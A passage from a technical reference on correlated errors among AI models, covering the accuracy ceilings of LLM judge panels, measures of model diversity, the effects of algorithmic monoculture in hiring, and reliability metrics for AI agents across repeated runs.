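| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The results on 1,000 MNLI items give this outcome breakdown:

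| | Panel right | Panel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All nine agree | 290 | 29 |
| Split | 430 | 251 |

Unanimous votes were wrong 9.1% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%. Unanimity was still a sign of reliability, because split votes were wrong 37% of the time.

Kohli tried several ways to improve the panel. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature had almost no effect on the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or estimating each one's error pattern from the votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy it would have had if the judges' errors were independent. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those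 of other judges, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

Choosing judges from different developers wouldn't have helped much. The average correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same developer and 0.39 for other pairs. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.60.

### Questions that every model gets wrong

Some questions defeat the whole panel. If a system always outputs one of its members' answers, as a vote, a router or a cascade does, then it can't be right on a question that they all get wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often this happens, a rate known as co-failure, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. The ceiling in this table is 100% minus the co-failure rate:

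| Test | Models | Questions | Best single model | All wrong | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 67 | 330 | 83.6% | 17 (5.2%) | 94.8% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 82.5% | 5 (7.9%) | 92.1% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond), multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 84.6% | 0 | 100% |

The science result depends heavily on the multiple-choice format, because with 52 models and four options, at least one model will nearly always pick the right answer by luck. Chen therefore asked 79 of the same questions without the options and used five language models to grade the answers. All the models failed on 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%), whereas there were no questions that they all failed in multiple-choice form. The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%.

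Co-failure rates can't be worked out from pairwise correlations, since panels F and G have the same correlation but co-failure rates of 15% and 5%. For real language models, Chen tried a standard statistical model in which each one has a hidden score on each question, made up of a factor common to all of them and a part of its own, and fails if the score is too low. Fitted to the pairwise correlations on the mathematics test, it predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.1% of questions, but the true figure was 5.2%. Because that figure comes from only 17 questions, the ratio of the true figure to the predicted one is uncertain (1.7 to 3.4). The prediction was accurate for pairs and got worse as the pool grew, which suggests that almost every model fails on the same few questions, regardless of how it does on the rest.

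The same hidden-score model puts a limit on voting. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, prove that with equally accurate, equally correlated members, even the best possible way of combining yes-or-no answers has an error rate of at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(1−α) / √ρ )

where α is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every member is right 70% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the error rate never falls below 23%, however many members join. They also prove that with independent errors, the best panel of a given size consists simply of the most accurate models. It is only because errors are correlated that a weaker model can be the better addition.

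A panel can reach its accuracy ceiling only if something picks the right model for each question. On 480 easier questions, a perfect router would have been 4.4 points more accurate than the best single model. Chen trained a router to predict the right model from the question's wording, and it achieved about 9% of that gain, though the interval around this estimate included zero. When Chen had GPT-5-mini choose instead, it sent every question to the best overall model.

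### Hard questions and shared flaws

Correlated errors don't prove that models share a flaw, because errors also correlate when some questions are harder than others. System E from the previous section answers half its questions correctly 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time. Its calls on any given question are independent, yet across all questions their errors have a correlation of 0.51. A panel of unrelated models with the same success rates on those questions would have the same correlation.

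Researchers can test whether judges' errors correlate only because some questions are harder by checking whether the correlation persists among questions of similar difficulty. Kohli sorted the MNLI items into three groups by how much 100 people had disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This preserved the effect of difficulty and removed any other connection between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so most of it came from something other than difficulty, as measured by human disagreement.

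Some questions may therefore be hard for language models but easy for people. Three difficulty groups are also a coarse measure. With ten groups, difficulty explained between 13% and 34% of the panel's accuracy shortfall, depending on the dataset.

Which wrong answers the models choose is also evidence. If models merely lack the answer, their choices should be spread across the wrong options, but if they share a misconception, they should choose the same one, as they mostly did on Colombian law. Even this isn't conclusive, because exam writers often make one wrong option more tempting than the others.

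Models can also fail together because the test is flawed. Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that the fewest models answered correctly. Two depended on a government resolution that wasn't in the prompt, and one concerned a 2024 court ruling that the models had probably not seen in training. Another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Supplying the missing document or correcting the question would help with such failures, but using more varied models wouldn't.

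A rule that abstains when votes split can catch many errors that come from guessing, but not those that come from a shared misconception.

### Choosing models that write differently

A developer who wants panel members that fail differently needs a way to find them, preferably without testing every combination on the intended task. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (September 2026), Tieman and Markou proposed comparing how models write. They collected repeated responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts, then tested whether differences between the responses predicted shared errors on ten unrelated benchmarks.

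Their measure uses file compression, which shortens text by exploiting patterns in it. Two responses with the same patterns compress better together than apart. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined together, then

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two responses each compress to 400 bytes. If they compress to 800 bytes together, they share no patterns and the distance is 1. If they compress to 600 bytes together, the distance is 0.5.

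Response length and character frequencies also affect this distance. To remove their influence, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, measured the distances again and subtracted the values predicted from the shuffled versions. They call the remainder inferred generative-process diversity. Despite its name, this measure compares only text. They acknowledge that it can't identify the computation that produced the text, and that prompts and sampling settings can affect the measure.

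On all ten benchmarks, more diverse pairs of models were less likely to choose the same wrong answer, after controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning. The average rank correlation was −0.22, but it shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 with better measures of similarity in meaning, so the effect is modest.

They then calculated the Vendi score of all 501,942 possible panels of five models. This score is the effective number of distinct members, from 1 if all five are the same to 5 if they have nothing in common. They selected the 200 highest-scoring panels without using any benchmark answers. The lowest score among these 200 was only about 2.1.

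A diverse panel could do well simply because its members are good, so the comparison panels needed similarly accurate members. For each benchmark, Tieman and Markou split the questions in half at random, 20 times. On one half, they measured the average accuracy of each panel's members and the average gap in accuracy between them. They matched each diverse panel with others close to it on both measures, then scored all of them on the other half. The diverse panels were still slightly more capable, so Tieman and Markou corrected for this by regression, which reduced the average gain from 1.95 to 0.84 right answers per 100 questions.

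A panel gave an answer only if at least three of its five members agreed on it. These are the differences between diverse and matched panels, per 100 questions, on six of the benchmarks and on average over all ten:

| Benchmark | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | −1.2 | −4.3 | +5.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | +2.6 | −2.0 | −0.6 |
| MuSR | +1.5 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
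| WorldSense | +1.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.7 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Average of ten | +0.8 | −1.3 | +0.4 |

Diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers than matched panels on every benchmark, and more right answers on all except Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level academic questions. Matched panels got only 12.4% of those questions right and 47.0% wrong. On every other benchmark, right majorities were more than twice as common as wrong ones, so breaking up a wrong majority probably let the right answer win more often. On MMLU-Pro, wrong answers fell by as much as right answers rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a right majority seldom replaced the wrong one, so the panel gave no answer.

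When the members of a panel are weak, diversity can make a correct majority less likely. Five members that are each right 15% of the time would produce a correct majority on 15% of questions if they always agreed, but on only 2.7% if their answers were independent.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the diverse panels' average accuracy was 1.2 points lower. But they produced 4.3 fewer false majorities per 100 questions and showed their uncertainty more often, so someone who treats a majority as settling the question might prefer them.

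But the diverse panels were no better at choosing which questions to answer. Both kinds of panel were right on about 21% of the questions they answered, so the extra abstentions removed right and wrong answers in nearly the same proportion as random abstention would have. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points and an abstention scores 0, the diverse panels score higher when w is above 0.28. Both kinds of panel then have negative scores, however, so refusing every question would score higher than either.

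The improvement on the other benchmarks is more useful because diverse panels made fewer errors while answering almost as many questions. On the seven benchmarks where Tieman and Markou could compare panels at equal coverage, diverse panels gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and matched panels gave 15.4. The advantage disappeared when four of the five members had to agree. Diverse panels then answered fewer questions than matched panels, and their answers were correct about as often.

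### Spread within models and between them

A panel can be uncertain because each model gives varying answers or because the models contradict each other. Collaborative Entropy, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *COE*, introduced, measures the two separately. Each model answers the question several times, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. If pᵢ is model i's distribution over these groups, wᵢ is its weight and p̄ is the weighted average of the distributions, then for K models

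Collaborative Entropy = (H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)) / K + Σ wᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

The first part is the average entropy of the models' own answers. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log₂ (p(c)/q(c)), to measure how far each model is from the average. Here are four cases with three models and three possible answers:

| Models' answers | Within models | Between models | Total, in bits |
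|---|---|---|---|
| All always give the same answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each always gives a different answer | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Each gives all three equally often | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |
| Each splits evenly between a different pair | 1 | 0.58 | 1.58 |

In the second row, more sampling from the same models is pointless, because each is already consistent. In the third, the question may have several good answers. The total is the same in both rows, so a user needs the two parts to tell them apart. With equal weights, this split is the entropy decomposition from the start of this reference, and the total is the entropy of the pooled answers.

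Sun and colleagues tested Collaborative Entropy on 200 trivia questions with three small models. They measured its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a right answer as more certain than a wrong one, for which guessing scores 0.5. Collaborative Entropy scored 0.772. On its own, the part that measures uncertainty between models scored 0.716, and the part that measures uncertainty within models scored 0.673.

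This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 200 questions each score has a standard error of roughly 0.035. The paper describes the average of the models' entropies as numerically the same as the part within models, yet the average scored 0.687 and the part within models 0.673, which also suggests that small differences mean little. The better ranking didn't help with abstention either. Dropping the least certain fifth of questions raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 39.4%, the same gain as with the part within models alone.

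Sun and colleagues point out that the spread within models and the spread between them each have more than one cause. A model that doesn't know an answer may invent a new one each time, which raises the spread within models. Differences in style can make equivalent answers look different, which raises the spread between models.

### What the members disagree about

Two panels can both split three to two even though the minority has a strong argument in one and a weak argument in the other. DiscoUQ (Jiang, 2026) accounts for this difference by using the members' reasoning as well as the vote count. When five members disagree, a language model reads their reasoning and scores how much evidence the two sides share, how much new information the minority adds, how strong the minority's argument is, how assertive the majority sounds and how complex the reasoning is. It also notes whether the two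 sides diverge early or late. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, converts these features and the vote count into a probability that the majority is right.

Jiang's main tests used one model, Qwen3.5-27B, with five different role prompts, such as "devil's advocate". The table gives the AUROC on four question sets, with the average calibration error in the last column:

| Method | StrategyQA | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ARC-Challenge | Average | Calibration error |
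|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote count | 0.647 | 0.841 | 0.798 | 0.796 | 0.770 | 8.4 points |
| Model reads all five answers | 0.670 | 0.822 | 0.805 | 0.868 | 0.791 | 9.8 points |
| DiscoUQ | 0.706 | 0.870 | 0.867 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 3.6 points |

DiscoUQ did best on three of the four sets but did worse than a plain vote count on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy there was about 96%, so there were few errors to learn from and the scores are imprecise.

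The calibration comparison favours DiscoUQ because it was trained on labelled answers and the other two methods were not. A developer with the same labels could also calibrate the vote count by measuring how often three-to-two votes are right. But this wouldn't improve the ranking. On StrategyQA, a regression using only the vote count had an AUROC of 0.637, compared with 0.706 for all the features.

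The second method in the table has a different advantage: the model that reads the five answers can overrule the majority. On MMLU, this method could answer 91.2% of questions while staying at least 95% accurate, compared with 65.6% for DiscoUQ and 40.4% for the vote count. Its confidence scores ranked answers less well than DiscoUQ's, but the method evidently made fewer errors.

Jiang also replaced two of the five members with a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B. On TruthfulQA, the members then disagreed less often, but their disagreements were more informative, and the vote count's AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.881. This gain was larger than the one DiscoUQ had achieved by using the original panel's reasoning. On StrategyQA, mixing models raised the vote count's AUROC from 0.647 to 0.675 but lowered DiscoUQ's from 0.706 to 0.687.

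When all five members agree, DiscoUQ has no disagreement to analyse and uses default values for its features. It therefore does little about unanimous errors.

### One better model or a better panel

In many of these studies, the best single model got more answers right than the panel. Tieman and Markou's diverse panels got 72.4% right by majority vote and 78.1% by taking the most common answer, while their best members averaged 84.7%. Tieman and Markou picked each best member on one half of the questions and scored it on the other, so luck doesn't explain its lead. Using the best member instead of the majority vote added 12.3 right answers per 100 questions, compared with 0.8 from choosing a more diverse panel.

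Differences in accuracy between panel members are part of the reason. Chen formed all 455 possible panels of three from 15 models. On difficult questions, the panel's vote was on average 10 points less accurate than its best member, because two weaker models could outvote a strong one. For models of similar accuracy, Chen compared three answers from different models with three from the best model alone. The mixed panel was 2.7 points more accurate on average, and its errors were less correlated (0.42 versus 0.80). On MATH-500, its advantage was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.

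More accurate members can also reduce shared errors by more than varied ones do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1−p₁) p₂(1−p₂))

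If two models each wrongly accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering the error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read models' judgements from their internal activations. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

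The case for using a single model depends on the developer knowing which one is best. Finding this out requires labelled questions from the same task, and the best model can differ between similar tasks. Kohli's most accurate judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. Without labels, a vote is a reasonable way to avoid relying on a poor model. For example, it would have been reasonable for someone choosing among the 15 models tested on Colombian law without knowing their accuracy.

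A panel can also abstain. By majority vote, Tieman and Markou's diverse panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with about 15.3 for the panels' best members, which answered every question. But the best members also gave 12.3 more right answers per 100, so the panel is preferable only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than three times the credit for a right one. A fairer comparison would let the best model abstain too, for example when its confidence is low.

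A developer can also take every answer from the best model and use a second model only as a check, so that a weaker model's answer never replaces a stronger model's. The check's usefulness then depends on the share of the best model's errors on which the second model disagrees. In the example with 20% error rates, this share is 51% when the correlation is 0.36 and 59% when it is 0.26.

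## Separate systems judging the same people

Several models often affect the same person even though nobody combines their answers. Each company a job seeker applies to may use a different screening tool, and someone may try three voice assistants before finding one that recognises their speech. In these cases, the important result is the set of outcomes each person gets. The effective number of votes doesn't apply because there is no vote.

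*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) records these outcomes in a failure matrix, with a row for each person and a column for each system. An entry is 1 if the system got that person wrong and 0 if it got them right. The average of a column is that system's error rate. A row of 1s is a systemic failure, meaning every system got that person wrong.

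Suppose three hiring tools each wrongly reject 20% of a group of qualified applicants. The number who get no acceptance at all depends on how the errors overlap:

| Errors | No tool rejects | One rejects | Two reject | All three reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 51.2% | 38.4% | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Complete overlap | 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No overlap | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The average error rate is 20% in every row. Toups and colleagues call outcomes homogeneous if the systems all succeed together, and all fail together, more often than independent systems with the same error rates would.

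### Errors that three commercial systems share

They applied this test to systems from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using a record of the systems' answers on eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. The tasks were judging whether a text is positive or negative, naming the emotion on a face and recognising spoken words. Each task had three systems, and each row of the matrix was a test item. In this table, the expected figures come from multiplying the three error rates:

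| Dataset | Task | Error rates | All wrong, expected | All wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | Faces | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT | Speech | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI | Text | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| FLUENT | Speech | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1.0% |

All eleven datasets had homogeneous outcomes. The systemic failure rate was often about half the error rate of the most accurate system, so a user whom that system failed had only about an even chance of finding another that worked.

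*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures homogeneity by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. This ratio is 4 for RAFDB and 22 for WAIMAI, although systemic failures were more than twice as common on RAFDB. The ratio can be much higher when systems are more accurate. If three systems fail on exactly the same cases, it is 25 when each has 20% error and 2,500 when each has 2% error. It is safer to report both the observed and expected rates.

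As with panels of language models, some of the overlap comes from items that are hard for any system. Suppose each hiring tool wrongly rejects 70% of one quarter of the applicants, perhaps because their careers are unusual, and 3.3% of the rest. Each tool's error rate is still 20%. Even if the tools decide independently about each applicant, all three wrongly reject the same 8.6% of applicants, more than ten times the 0.8% in the table. To fit a model of this kind to their data, Toups and colleagues typically had to assume that 20% to 30% of items were two to five times harder than average. But the systems also failed together on some faces whose emotion was obvious to nearly all of ten human labellers.

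Improving one system did little to reduce systemic failures, the items that all three systems got wrong. Toups and colleagues examined each case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year. On average, 27% of the system's initial errors were systemic failures, but only 10% of the errors it corrected were. Amazon's system, for example, cut its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 points, but it created as many systemic failures as it corrected (78), so their number didn't fall. Accuracy on hard items would probably improve more slowly in any case, but someone relying on the falling error rate would have expected some drop in systemic failures.

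### Two skin cancer models and two dermatologists

Human experts also make the same mistakes. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, using biopsies to establish which lesions were malignant. Both pairs were right together or wrong together more often than they would have been if their errors were independent, and the effect was stronger for the dermatologists. The dermatologists were both right on 356 images and both wrong on 155, or 24%. If their errors had been independent, with the same average error rate, they would both have been wrong on at most 12% of the images.

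On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent, while on the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. For the dermatologists, the excess didn't vary significantly with skin tone. Checking one model against the other would therefore have been least useful for patients with dark skin. The comparison included only two models and two doctors, so it is weak evidence about either group in general.

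### Correlated errors in language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
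| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same developer agreed more on their errors, by 6.6 points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. These estimates control for accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as size and architecture. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on their errors more, by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM.

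This suggests that better models are becoming more alike. But an accurate model's remaining errors are mostly on difficult questions, which may more often have the tempting wrong options or flaws described earlier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for differences in difficulty.

The developer effect also appears in newer models, though it is small. Among the 15 models in Chen's main 2026 experiments, the average error correlation on a mix of easier questions was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families. On harder questions, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

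Shared errors can also distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, that model overrated less accurate models, because their wrong answers were marked right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

### Hiring simulations

Kim and colleagues had 20 language models from five developers rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. People also rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs, and the researchers treated the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different developers had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of this correlation may come from the human ratings, because an odd rating from a person produces a similar "error" in every model.

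They then simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 companies ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every company used the same model, 75% would get none, because the companies would all interview the same people. Using different models therefore greatly reduced exclusion, but much less than independent decisions would have. Limiting the companies to one developer's models, or to each developer's latest model, made exclusion only somewhat more common.

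Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested the base and post-trained versions of ten newer open models. A base model has only learned to predict text, while a post-trained model has had further training, for example to follow instructions. Each model repeatedly chose between two invented job applicants. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that applicant less than half the time. The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. The rate would have been about 1% if the models had chosen independently, with no overall preference.

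Most of the increase came from greater agreement on matters other than race, gender and age. Bone and colleagues attribute it to the post-trained models giving more weight to qualifications. One applicant has to lose each comparison, so ten perfect judges would exclude about half the applicants. Every model also compared each applicant with the same rival, whereas real employers have different pools of applicants.

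The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of applicants over 40 and 14.5% of those under 40. Across eight combinations of race, gender and age, exclusion rates ranged from 2.9% to 8.3% with the base models and from 12.2% to 21.7% with the post-trained ones. Bone and colleagues conclude that post-training made inequality worse. The gap between the highest and lowest rates widened from 5.4 percentage points to 9.5, but the ratio between them fell from 2.9 to 1.8.

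### Four million real applications

Real data on how different employers treated the same applicant are rare because employers usually can't see each other's decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses data from pymetrics, a company whose models screen applicants by how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from late 2018 to 2022. The models usually differed between positions but all used many of the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days.

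The models recommended against 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If decisions were independent and every position rejected applicants at the average rate, those figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This calculation is rough because positions differed in selectivity, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and still found more systemic rejection than independence predicts, whatever the number of applications.

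Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which Kline and colleagues sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there closely matched the independent baseline, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess may be specific to screening by a single vendor. But Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, so separate employers might also agree about them.

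Bommasani and colleagues applied 495 models to 939 people in the pymetrics data, and everyone got recommendations from at least 52 of the models. However, people would have to apply to about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring their chance of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Averages also hid differences between racial groups. Over all positions, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white applicants, above the 80% threshold in US guidelines on employment discrimination. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each position separately, the ratio was significantly below that threshold in 10.6% of positions.

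### When shared failure is worse

Whether overlapping errors do more harm than scattered ones depends on how many of the systems must judge each person correctly. In the example with three hiring tools, complete overlap leaves 20% of applicants without an acceptance, compared with 0.8% if errors are independent and none if they never overlap. If the three systems are instead fraud checks, and a customer's payment must pass all of them, complete overlap blocks 20% of customers, compared with 48.8% if errors are independent and 60% if they never overlap. If each wrong rejection does the same harm however many others the person receives, all three patterns are equally bad because each produces 60 wrong rejections per 100 people.

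Even when each person needs only one acceptance, there may not be enough for everyone. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up unemployed whether or not employers share an algorithm. If two firms each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is always left out. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm hires the first firm's runner-up.

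Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with 60 applicants and 30 companies that each had one job. When all the companies used the same model, successful applicants got jobs they liked more, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying to 30 companies instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when rankings were random. A shared model therefore gave less of an advantage to people with time to apply widely. The shared model was worse for employers, because the best applicants were less likely to be hired than when companies used different models.

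The argument about a fixed number of jobs doesn't apply to things that aren't scarce. A voice assistant can recognise one more person's speech without failing to recognise another's, and one patient's correct diagnosis doesn't prevent another's. In these cases, spreading errors across different people can reduce the number whom every system fails.

Hiring tools often decide only which applicants a person will consider. Kathleen Creel argues that applicants whom every tool screens out have had no chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing the screening is usually worth little unless it leads to a job, although an interview can provide practice and encouragement.

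It also matters whether the shared rejections are correct. The failure matrix counts only errors, but the three hiring studies counted all rejections, which can make accurate tools look harmfully homogeneous. Suppose 30 of 100 applicants can't do the job. Three tools each reject 90% of them and 10% of the other 70, with independent errors within each group. Each tool rejects 34 applicants, so the independent baseline for rejection by all three is 3.9%. The actual figure is 21.9%, and nearly all of those applicants are unqualified.

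Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they couldn't tell which explanation applied. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that language models' shared rejections are mostly correct. It found that many models didn't consistently choose the better-qualified candidate or reliably abstain when two were equally qualified.

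If separate systems each have useful information, employers could combine them. Hedden and Raghavan simulated companies that estimate each candidate's ability with some error. The people hired were weakest on average when all the companies relied on one estimate, stronger when the companies had separate estimates, and strongest when every company used the average of all the estimates, which is an ensemble. They doubt that this is always practical, since someone would have to collect and maintain all the information that the separate systems use.

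They are more concerned that a shared system could stop learning about people it has underrated. If it always recommends whoever looks best so far, a good candidate who makes a poor start may never get another chance. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, separate groups that didn't share results identified the better option more often than a single group that did. A shared system could avoid this by sometimes recommending less proven candidates, but each employer would prefer that another take the risk.

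## AI agents across repeated runs and in teams

An AI agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, for example to search the web, edit files or issue refunds, and usually takes many steps to finish a task. Developers mostly report an agent's success rate, the share of tasks it completes, but two agents with the same success rate can differ in which tasks they fail, how much work each run takes and how much damage a failure does. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two file-management agents that both complete 80% of their tasks, but one fails by putting documents in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting them.

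Rabanser and colleagues measured such differences with twelve scores in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24.

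In their protocol, each agent attempted every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, leaving only variation from sources such as rounding and server load. They then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and different data formats.

### Outcome consistency

If p is the share of a task's runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². The agent's score is the average over all tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if every run has the same result, 0.36 if one run differs and 0.04 if two do. Here are four invented agents:

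| Chance of success | Success rate | Consistency, unlimited runs | Expected score, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 90% on every task | 90% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0% on every task | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The first two agents have the same success rate but very different consistency, a difference the measure is meant to detect. However, an agent that always fails gets a perfect score, well above one that succeeds nine times in ten. Rabanser and colleagues intend the measure to be independent of capability, and argue that an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to debug and deploy safely than one that fails unpredictably.

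The second agent scores 0.20 instead of 0 because five coin tosses are often lopsided. In general, if q is the true chance of success and K the number of runs, the expected score is

(2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q)/K

For a 50% chance, the second term is 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three, so scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's companion website, explains that an earlier formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results. The researchers replaced it with one that describes the observed runs without estimating what further runs would do. That estimate is (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), which averages 0 for a coin toss. It also equals twice the chance that two different runs agree, minus 1, so it is the self-consistency score on a different scale.

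The number of runs matters for the published results. The tracker's τ-bench pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* give figures that fit three runs per task, not five. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5%, for example, is 62 out of 78 runs, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives that percentage. Assuming three runs, the two published figures for each model determine how many tasks had mixed results, and nearly determine the rest:

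| Model | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Tasks always solved | Mixed | Always failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 1–3 | 7 | 16–18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 12–13 | 6 | 7–8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 18–19 | 5 | 2–3 |

The strongest model's success rate was nearly four times the weakest model's, but its outcome consistency was only 0.07 higher, a difference of two fewer mixed tasks out of 26. Haiku is consistent mainly because it always fails the same tasks. The counts in the last three columns break down the outcomes of repeated runs and are much easier to interpret than the consistency score.

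*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports pass counts for an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet, which attempted 87 tasks five times each. The agent passed 24 tasks at least once, but only half of those (12) every time. It had the same result in all five runs on 75 tasks, so its outcome consistency must be at least 0.86, but it failed every run on 63 of those 75.

Two other common measures are based on whether attempts succeed. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes pass@k as the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k as the chance that all k do. In its example, an agent has a 20% chance of success on three quarters of tasks and an 80% chance on the rest, or 35% on average. Its pass@3 is 61% and its pass^3 is 13%. An agent with a 35% chance on every task would have a pass@3 of 73% and a pass^3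 of 4%. The first agent is therefore better for someone who needs all three attempts at a task to succeed, and the second for someone who needs only one success in three attempts.

The gap between pass@k and pass^k also shows whether retrying could help. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage data analysis, ran each task three times. On one group of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, so it either succeeded on all three attempts at each task or failed on all three. On another group, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and their failures tended to recur.

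### Action paths, disruptions and confidence

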